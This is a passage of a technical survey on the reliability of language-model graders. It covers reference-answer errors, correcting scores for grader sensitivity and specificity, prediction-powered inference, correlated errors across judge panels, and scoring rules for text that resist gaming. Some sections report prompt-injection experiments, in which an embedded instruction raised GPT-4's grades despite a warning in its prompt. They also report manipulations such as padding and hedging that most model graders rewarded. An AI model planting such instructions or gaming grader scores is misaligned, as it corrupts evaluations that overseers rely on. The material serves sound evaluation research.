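**Recent events.** A grader may not know about events after its training data ends, so a correct reference answer can contradict what it learned in training. The closest evidence comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which replaced reference answers with false ones and told 13 graders to judge only by the reference supplied. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 98.0% to 89.6% when it was a plausible one. GPT-5's fell only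 from 97.6% to 95.1% and from 100% to 99.7%, respectively.

A real but unfamiliar outcome is more like a plausible replacement than a random one, so the smaller losses from plausible replacements are probably the better guide. Reasoning also seems to help. On another dataset, Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points under random replacements without reasoning and 7.2 with it. Detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem.

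The graders mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the replaced reference. In a forecasting test, the same error would penalise forecasters who correctly predicted an outcome that the grader rates as unlikely.

Asking the grader to work out its own answer first could make its grading worse. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helped when the grader's answer was right, but that a grader confident in a wrong answer graded against it and marked down correct answers. A grader will often be wrong about events that happened after its training.

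A model grader may favor confident prose, giving "Svyrydenko will be confirmed" more credit than "Svyrydenko will probably be confirmed" even if both forecasters state 70%. This bias is plausible, but its size in 2026 models is unclear, especially for forecasts. A tester could measure it by rewriting forecasts in cautious and assertive language, with the claims and probabilities unchanged, and comparing the grades. For short answers, a program can extract the name and the probability so that the grader never sees the hedging. This doesn't work for long forecasts, because "probably" may be part of the claim.

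### Correcting an average score

If a tester knows how often a grader errs, the overall score can be corrected without regrading every answer. Let θ be the true share of right answers. Sensitivity is the chance that the grader accepts a right answer, and specificity is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The grader accepts some right answers and some wrong ones, so

observed share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

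Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It equals the average of the correction for individual mistaken matches. That correction uses the same idea as surrogate scoring rules.

Suppose a grader accepts 60% of a model's answers. If its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.85, the true share of correct answers is 0.45/0.80, or about 56%. If its specificity is only 0.75, the true share is 0.35/0.70, or 50%. A grader that is more lenient with one model can reverse a ranking. Suppose its specificity is 0.75 for model A and 0.85 for model B, with a sensitivity of 0.95 for both. If it accepts 60% of A's answers and 58% of B's, A appears to lead, but the corrected shares are 50% for A and 54% for B.

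On a hard test, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 will make a forecaster that is right 30% of the time appear to be right 39% of the time.

Strict graders make scores too low. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on legal answers with human ones. People and the model both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The model rejected another 10.8% that people accepted, often because the answers were correct but underspecified, and accepted 0.9% that people rejected. Taking the human verdicts as correct, the model's sensitivity was therefore 0.85 and its specificity 0.97. The raw score from the model's verdicts was 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human verdicts.

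In practice, people have to grade a sample of answers to estimate the two rates, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance for the corrected score:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

where *p* is the observed share among *n* answers, *q*₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from *m*₁ right answers, and *q*₀ is the specificity, estimated from *m*₀ wrong ones. Take the 56% example, with 1,000 answers in the test and 100 human-checked answers of each kind. The 95% interval is about six points either way. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would be only three points either way, and would be centred on the wrong number.

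Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 checked answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The example is unusually favourable because the interval is cut off at zero. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 30% of answers, which implies that none of them is right. If the same grader accepted 50%, the interval from 200 checked answers would be about 21 points wide.

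They also work out how to divide the checks between right and wrong answers. When both rates are close to 1, the best ratio of wrong to right answers is approximately

(1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)].

On the hard test above, where the grader accepted 39% of answers, the ratio is about 2.7 wrong answers for every right one. A tester can't know which answers are wrong before checking them, so they need to check a small pilot sample first.

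Sometimes the model grader isn't worth using for this estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compare their method with using only human grades of the same number of test answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, human grades alone are more precise whenever both rates are below about 0.85. When both are 0.95, the corrected score is more precise if the true share lies between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough to improve on human grades alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

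### Prediction-powered inference

Human grades and model grades can also be combined, so that a poor model grader does less damage. In prediction-powered inference, the model grades every answer and people grade a random sample. The estimate is

human average on the sample + λ × (model average on all answers − model average on the sample).

Suppose people accept 54% of 200 sampled answers, while the model accepts 59% of the same answers and 60% of the whole test. With λ = 1, the estimate is 54% + (60% − 59%) = 55%. The model's leniency raises both of its averages, so it cancels in the subtraction. The remaining one-point difference shows that the sample was slightly harder than the whole test.

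A refined version, PPI++, chooses λ, the weight on the model's grades, to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the model grader is nearly useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades. If the model grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, and the test is very large, 200 human grades give about the same precision as 580 would without the model. The method needs only averages, so it also works with partial-credit grades and with forecast scores calculated from human and model grades.

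The human-checked answers have to be a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the basic version, with λ = 1, becomes biased if the checked answers come from a set with a different share of correct answers. Correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem and lets a tester reuse one checked sample for many models, but only if the grader has the same error rates on all of them.

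This assumption failed badly on Fiedler's biology questions. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 with Mistral Large as the grader. The true lead was +0.048.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Error rates shared by both models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
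| PPI++, separate sample for each model | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was about 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models therefore made a wrong result more extreme. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap between them, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends checking answers from each model, reporting the grader's error rates separately, and making weaker claims when the grader is poor.

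Short forecasts should be much easier to correct. A matcher that is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers has a divisor of 0.90, ten times Gemma 3's. Even so, telling closely ranked models apart takes many human checks. With the error rates in the PPI++ example and 200 checked answers per model, the 95% interval for the difference between two models is about six points either way.

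### Why a panel keeps its shared errors

Averaging several graders removes only the errors that differ between them. Feng and colleagues show how much a shared error can matter. They had two models answer trivia questions and state their confidence, then compared the stated confidence with recalibrated versions to find which had the lowest Brier penalty. When they used exact string matching to grade the answers, the recalibrated confidence they chose looked better than the stated confidence by 0.239 on 141 held-out answers. When humans graded the same answers, it was worse by 0.103.

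String matching had rejected 42% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. For two sets of confidences *A* and *B*, the grader's errors change the difference in average penalty, *A* minus *B*, by exactly

−2 × average of (*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴮ)(*s* − *y*),

where *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ are the confidences in an answer, *s* is the grader's verdict and *y* is the human one. In one case, the stated confidence in a correct answer was 100% and the recalibrated confidence was 72%. Graded correctly, the recalibrated figure had the higher penalty, by 0.08. Once string matching rejected the answer, it had the lower penalty, by 0.48. A grader that rejects right answers therefore favours whichever forecaster was less confident in them.

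On new questions, the disadvantage under human verdicts was only 0.017, and its 95% interval included zero. But the formula holds for any grader. Repeating a run doesn't remove a consistent error, and neither does adding different graders that see the same incomplete reference, because they tend to reject the same correct answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, which resembles answer matching. If the average correlation between the errors of *k* graders is φ, the panel is worth

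*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391 on the main dataset, so nine graders were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar graders could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is far less reassuring than nine independent votes would be.

Repeated votes from one model add even less information than votes from different models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 among repeated votes by Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes.

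On Kohli's main dataset, the panel was still right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a tester who doesn't know which grader is best. The tester could identify the best one using a small set of human grades, which would also provide the sample needed to correct its scores.

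## Scoring text so that gaming the grader does not pay

A model grader can agree well with human graders and still be easy to exploit. Researchers usually measure agreement on texts that were not written to get a high score from the grader. If a developer then trains a model on the grader's scores, or uses them to pick the best of several models, whatever earns undeserved credit becomes more common in the texts, and the old agreement figures no longer apply.

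In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) found that an AI grader could agree closely with an instructor and still be easy to exploit. GPT-4 graded students' reviews of each other's homework by comparing each review with the instructor's review of the same homework. In one class, its ranking of the 23 students had a correlation of 0.84 with the instructor's. The researchers then added an instruction to every review, telling the grader to score it slightly higher than it deserved. The grader's prompt warned of such tricks and told it to give a zero if it detected one, but the average score still rose by 0.10 to 0.14 in the three classes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

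*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates two requirements for a score. A score is "statistically aligned" if it correlates with human ratings. It is "strategically aligned" if a writer can't raise it with changes that add no relevant information. Proper scoring rules are strategically aligned for stated probabilities, and two methods try to extend this property to text. Researchers have tested one on students' reviews of homework and the other on reviews, summaries and answers to questions, but neither on forecasts.

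### Turning a text into reports on a list of points

The first method, ElicitationGPT, needs a set of trusted reference texts about similar items, such as an instructor's reviews of several solutions to one exercise.

1. A language model summarises the references as a list of points, each of which can be true or false of an item.
2. The model records whether each reference agrees with each point. The share that agree is the prior probability, which is what somebody should believe before looking at a particular item.
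3. The model reads the text to be graded and records "agrees", "disagrees" or "not mentioned" for each point.
4. A proper scoring rule compares these reports with the reference for the same item. It treats "not mentioned" as a statement of the prior probability.

Wu and Hartline use a rule that gives ½ for not mentioning a point. Let *u* be the share of references that take the less common view of a point, so *u* is at most ½. The other scores are:

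- for stating the less common view, 1 if the reference agrees and ½ − *u*/(2(1 − *u*)) if it doesn't;
- for stating the more common view, ½ + *u*/(2(1 − *u*)) if the reference agrees and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an assessor writes of a research proposal, "The method is sound, but the sample is too small." The expert reference contains both points and a third, that the budget is unrealistic.

| Point | References that agree with it | Assessor | Reference for this proposal | Score |
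|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method is sound | 80% | agrees | agrees | 0.625 |
| The sample is large enough | 75% | disagrees | disagrees | 1 |
| The budget is realistic | 60% | not mentioned | disagrees | 0.5 |

The average is 0.71. Spotting the small sample earns more than approving the method, because most proposals have a large enough sample.

An assessor who hasn't looked at the budget gains nothing on average by guessing. "Realistic" has a 60% chance of scoring 0.83 and otherwise scores 0, while "unrealistic" has a 40% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0.17. Both average 0.5, the same as leaving the budget out. If the grader gave 0 for an unmentioned point, guessing would always score higher on average than leaving the budget out. If the grader left unmentioned points out of the average, the assessor would do best to write only "The sample is too small", which would score 1.

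(Anyone programming this rule should check the values. Wu and Hartline's formula for yes/no points swaps the two scores for wrong reports. With the printed version, an assessor who knew nothing about the budget would average 0.57 by calling it realistic.)

References also leave points out. Wu and Hartline treat omissions as approval, so an assessor who rightly called the budget unrealistic would score 0.17 if the reference had overlooked the problem. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead average the score over the views the reference might have taken, weighted by the prior. With the rule above, every report on that point scores 0.5, which is fairer to an assessor who notices something the reference missed.

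The method assumes that an assessor either knows the truth about a point or knows no more than the prior. That is reasonable for homework, where reviewers can point to a mistake. Forecasters usually know more than the prior but are not certain, and the three possible reports can't distinguish "the coalition will fall" from "the coalition will probably fall". Long forecasts therefore still need a stated probability for each claim.

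### What the language model has to read correctly

If the language model reads every text perfectly, honesty gives the best expected score, because the numerical scoring rule is proper. Two weaker guarantees hold even when the model makes mistakes.

Wu and Hartline prove that an assessor who hasn't looked at the item can't expect to score higher than they would by mentioning nothing, no matter how badly the model reads the text or what tricks the text contains. The model turns the text into a list of reports, and no fixed list beats the prior on average against a reference drawn at random from the group. An assessor can change the reports by including an instruction to award full marks, but can't make them match a reference they know nothing about. The result holds only if the model doesn't know which reference it will compare the text with.

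Lu, Wu and colleagues state that honesty remains best for assessors who do know something if the model misreads a point less than half the time. If it confuses "realistic" and "unrealistic" 10% of the time, an assessor who knows that the reference describes the budget as unrealistic expects a score of 0.9 for writing that, 0.5 for leaving it out and 0.1 for writing the opposite. But the error rate has to stay below half for every text an assessor could write, and a system trained on the score could learn a phrasing that the model always misreads.

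The guarantee also assumes that the model reads the references correctly. A badly chosen list of points can make the score measure trivia, though it doesn't reward lying. To avoid this, Wu and Hartline's most consistent version scores only the two topics with the most points, because a topic with few points, such as length, probably takes little effort to comment on. The table compares this version with asking GPT-4 for a score directly. Each figure is a correlation between rankings of students.

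| Class | Students | Points, with instructor's scores | Direct, with instructor's scores | Points, with course grades | Direct, with course grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Algorithms 2 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Mechanism design | 12 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The direct score matched the instructor better in two of the three classes, while the point-by-point score matched students' course grades better in all three. With so few students, these differences are weak evidence. A correlation of 0.65 among 23 students has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

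Lu, Wu and colleagues try to bring the rule's scores closer to the instructor's while still encouraging honest reports. For each point, the rule needs six values, one for each combination of three possible reports and two possible truths. They choose the values that best match the instructor's scores while keeping the rule proper. On 516 reviews from the two algorithms classes, the fitted rule's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's, compared with 0.29 for the unfitted rule. But each assignment had only 23 or 24 reviews, and every point added six values to fit, so some of the gain may be overfitting unless the researchers measured it on reviews left out of the fit.

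### Judgments that no outcome will settle

ElicitationGPT treats the reference text as the truth, but there may be no text reliable enough for that when the question is whether a paper is novel. The second method instead rewards a text for the information it shares with another text about the same item, which was written independently and may be no better. This is a form of peer prediction, a family of schemes that reward people according to how their reports relate to those of others.

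Mutual information measures how much reading one text helps to predict the other. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that two writers produce texts *x* and *y* about the same item, and let *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*) be the probabilities of each text on its own. Then

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))].

The fraction is the number of times more likely *y* becomes once a reader has seen *x*. If the texts are unrelated, it is always 1 and the mutual information is 0. A second version, based on what statisticians call total variation, is

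½ Σ |*P*(*x*, *y*) − *P*(*x*) *P*(*y*)|.

This lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well an ideal reader could tell pairs of texts about the same item from pairs about different items.

Suppose half of all papers are flawed, and two reviewers each give the right verdict 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both write "flawed" for 34% of papers and "sound" for another 34%. If their verdicts were unrelated, each figure would be 25%. The total-variation information is 0.18. If the first reviewer now changes half of its "flawed" verdicts to "sound" at random, to seem kinder, the information falls to 0.09.

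A writer can't raise the mutual information between two texts by rewriting one of them without looking again at the item or the other text. A reader could make the same changes to the original, so the new version can't reveal more about the other text than the original did. This is the data-processing inequality, *I*(*X*′; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*), where *X* is the original text, *X*′ is the rewritten version and *Y* is the other text. A reviewer who goes back to the paper and finds another flaw can still score higher.

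### Estimating shared information

Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so researchers use language models to estimate the information.

The Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) rewards a review for how well it predicts what another reviewer wrote (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*). One version uses the probability a language model gives each word or word fragment of the other review. Another breaks that review into statements and asks a model how strongly the first review supports each.

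**GEM.** Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, also subtract what the model could have predicted without the review. The score is

log *P*(*y* | *x*) − log *P*(*y*).

If the other review has a log-probability of −200 by itself and −188 after the model has read the first, the score is 12. The subtracted term doesn't depend on *x*, so it doesn't change the writer's incentives. Before scoring, a language model rewrites both texts in a standard style, so that similar phrasing counts for less. GEM needs the model's word-by-word probabilities, which some providers don't offer. *PromptNCE* (2026) asks for probabilities in a prompt instead, but calls it an open question whether language models can give usable ones this way.

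Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, compute **TVD-MI** by asking a language model whether two texts seem to come from the same source. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model accepts, plus the share of different-source pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it accepts 80% of the same-source pairs and rejects 90% of the different-source pairs, the score is 0.7. This is the same formula as the divisor used to correct a grader's average, sensitivity + specificity − 1.

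TVD-MI estimates the total-variation version of mutual information, which is easier to establish from a small sample. Robertson and Koyejo prove a limit on how much ordinary mutual information anyone can certify without assumptions about how the texts are distributed. With 100 pairs of texts, that limit is about 13 in the units of the GEM example, and doubling it would take about 63,000 pairs. The limit for the total-variation version is already almost 1, the maximum, with 100 pairs.

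### One score by hand

The measure that did best in the 2026 comparison combines TVD-MI's mismatched pairs with GPPM's statements. A language model breaks the reference into statements and decides whether the candidate text supports each one. A supported statement scores ½ and any other scores −½. The grader averages these scores, then subtracts the average the same candidate text gets against references about unrelated items.

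In the same example, one assessor wrote of the research proposal, "The method is sound, but the sample is too small." Suppose another assessor made four statements.

| Statement in the matching reference | Supported? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The method suits the question | yes | ½ |
| The sample is too small | yes | ½ |
| The budget leaves out staff costs | no | −½ |
| The team has no statistician | no | −½ |

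The average for the matching reference is 0. The grader then draws four references about other proposals, each with four statements. Two of them also approve of the method, and the candidate supports no other statement in the four references. Their averages are −0.25, −0.25, −0.5 and −0.5, which have a mean of −0.375. The score is 0 − (−0.375) = 0.375. This equals the share of the matching reference's statements that the candidate supports (50%) minus the share for the unrelated references (12.5%).

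Removing the comment on the sample would lower the score by 0.25, while removing the approval of the method would lower it by only 0.125, because that remark also fits other proposals. A sentence such as "The topic is important" adds nothing to the score on average if it fits unrelated references as often as matching ones.

However, the formula has no penalty for extra claims about the proposal. An assessor could add six guesses about what might be wrong with it. If one guess was that the budget leaves out staff costs, and none matched the unrelated references, the score would rise to 0.625. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the true information and not to the estimate. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test TVD-MI against texts that add details to increase the overlap.

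### The degradation and manipulation tests

Xu, Lu and colleagues compared these measures with ordinary model graders on seven datasets. Three contain reviews of papers or student work, two contain summaries and two contain answers to questions. Four of the seven have numerical human ratings. Every measure compared a candidate text with a reference.

The researchers first changed the candidates in ways meant to remove information. They deleted every other sentence, with or without a model filling the gaps, and cut texts to about a tenth of their length. They also reversed verdicts, swapped in texts about other items, and had a model write "surface reports" from limited material such as a paper's abstract. A measure passed a test if its average score fell significantly. Not every change suited every dataset, so there were 37 tests.

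They then made changes meant to win credit without adding information, such as rephrasing a text, adding empty sentences, or hedging or exaggerating every claim. Other changes made the opinions more positive or more negative. In each of the 30 tests, a measure failed if its average score rose significantly.

| Measure | Average correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations rewarded (of 30) |
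|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as grader | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as grader | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as grader | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Statement-level measure | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |
| TVD-MI | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |

The model graders agreed best with people but rewarded most of the manipulations. The statement-level measure rewarded none, though it agreed with people much less. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference in how often manipulation worked, because Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a grader and none when it only had to decide which statements a text supported.

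The last column has to be read with the one before it. A score drawn at random would also pass nearly all the manipulation tests, since it would seldom rise significantly. TVD-MI's zero is weak evidence that it resists manipulation, because it also missed 15 of the 37 degradations. In Robertson and Koyejo's own experiments on conference reviews, it did little better than chance at telling pairs of faithful reviews from pairs with one manipulated or lazy review. The statement-level measure's zero is stronger evidence, because that measure detected 34 of the 37 degradations.

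Some of the graders' failures are also debatable. A rephrased review may be clearer, so a person might reasonably rate it higher. The surface reports are a doubtful test on question-answering data because a model wrote a new answer from the question alone, and that answer may be better than the original. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its scores for these new answers by 1.18 standard deviations on medical questions, which could be a serious mistake or a correct judgment.

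The tests also used a fixed list of tricks. In the original GEM experiments, rephrasing did not raise the score significantly. Xu, Lu and colleagues also let the rephrasing model reorganise reviews, and GEM's score for conference reviews rose by 0.07 standard deviations. The rise was small, but a system trained on a score would search for tricks far more persistently than the researchers did.

### When shared information misleads

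**Estimation error.** Xu, Lu and colleagues prove that if the expected score is within ε of the true information for every manipulation a writer might use, no such manipulation can raise the expected score by more than 2ε. But ε may be large. Two reviews of the same paper usually mention its subject, so an ideal reader could nearly always match them, and their true total-variation information is close to 1. If the average score is 0.375, ε is about 0.6 and the bound rules out almost nothing, so support for the statement-level measure has to come from the tests.

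The theory assumes that the two texts are related only because they are about the same item. But copies of one model also share habits and mistakes, which the score counts as information. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o had written all the references, GPT-4o might unfairly rank first. Assessors could also agree to fill their texts with the same easy details. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, but its theorems cover deception by one participant, not collusion.

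One partial remedy is to subtract the information in a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract, so that repeating it doesn't raise the score. The choice of synopsis can change the ranking. On reviews of 300 conference papers, several large models scored higher than the average human reviewer under GEM, and still did when the researchers subtracted the abstract. When they also subtracted the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers came first.

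A text can carry information without being true. In the example of the two reviewers, if the first always wrote the opposite of its real verdict, the mutual information would still be 0.18, because a reader could reverse every verdict. In practice, the statement-level measure depends on whether one text supports the other, and its scores fell significantly for reversed verdicts on all three review datasets. TVD-MI did not detect the reversal on two of them.

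Subtler falsehoods can score nearly as well as the truth. Robertson and Koyejo had a model write news summaries that invented conspiracy theories. Under TVD-MI, these scored 0.62, while faithful summaries scored 0.70 and summaries written by people scored 0.64. Conference reviews that misreported a paper's results scored 0.893, while faithful reviews scored 0.901.

These measures also give no credit for a true observation that nobody else made, and they reward a mistake that many people share. If most forecasters wrongly assume that a government will survive, each of them earns credit for writing what the others wrote. So graders should score forecasts against the outcome as soon as it is known, and reserve shared-information scores for judgments that will never have an outcome to check against.
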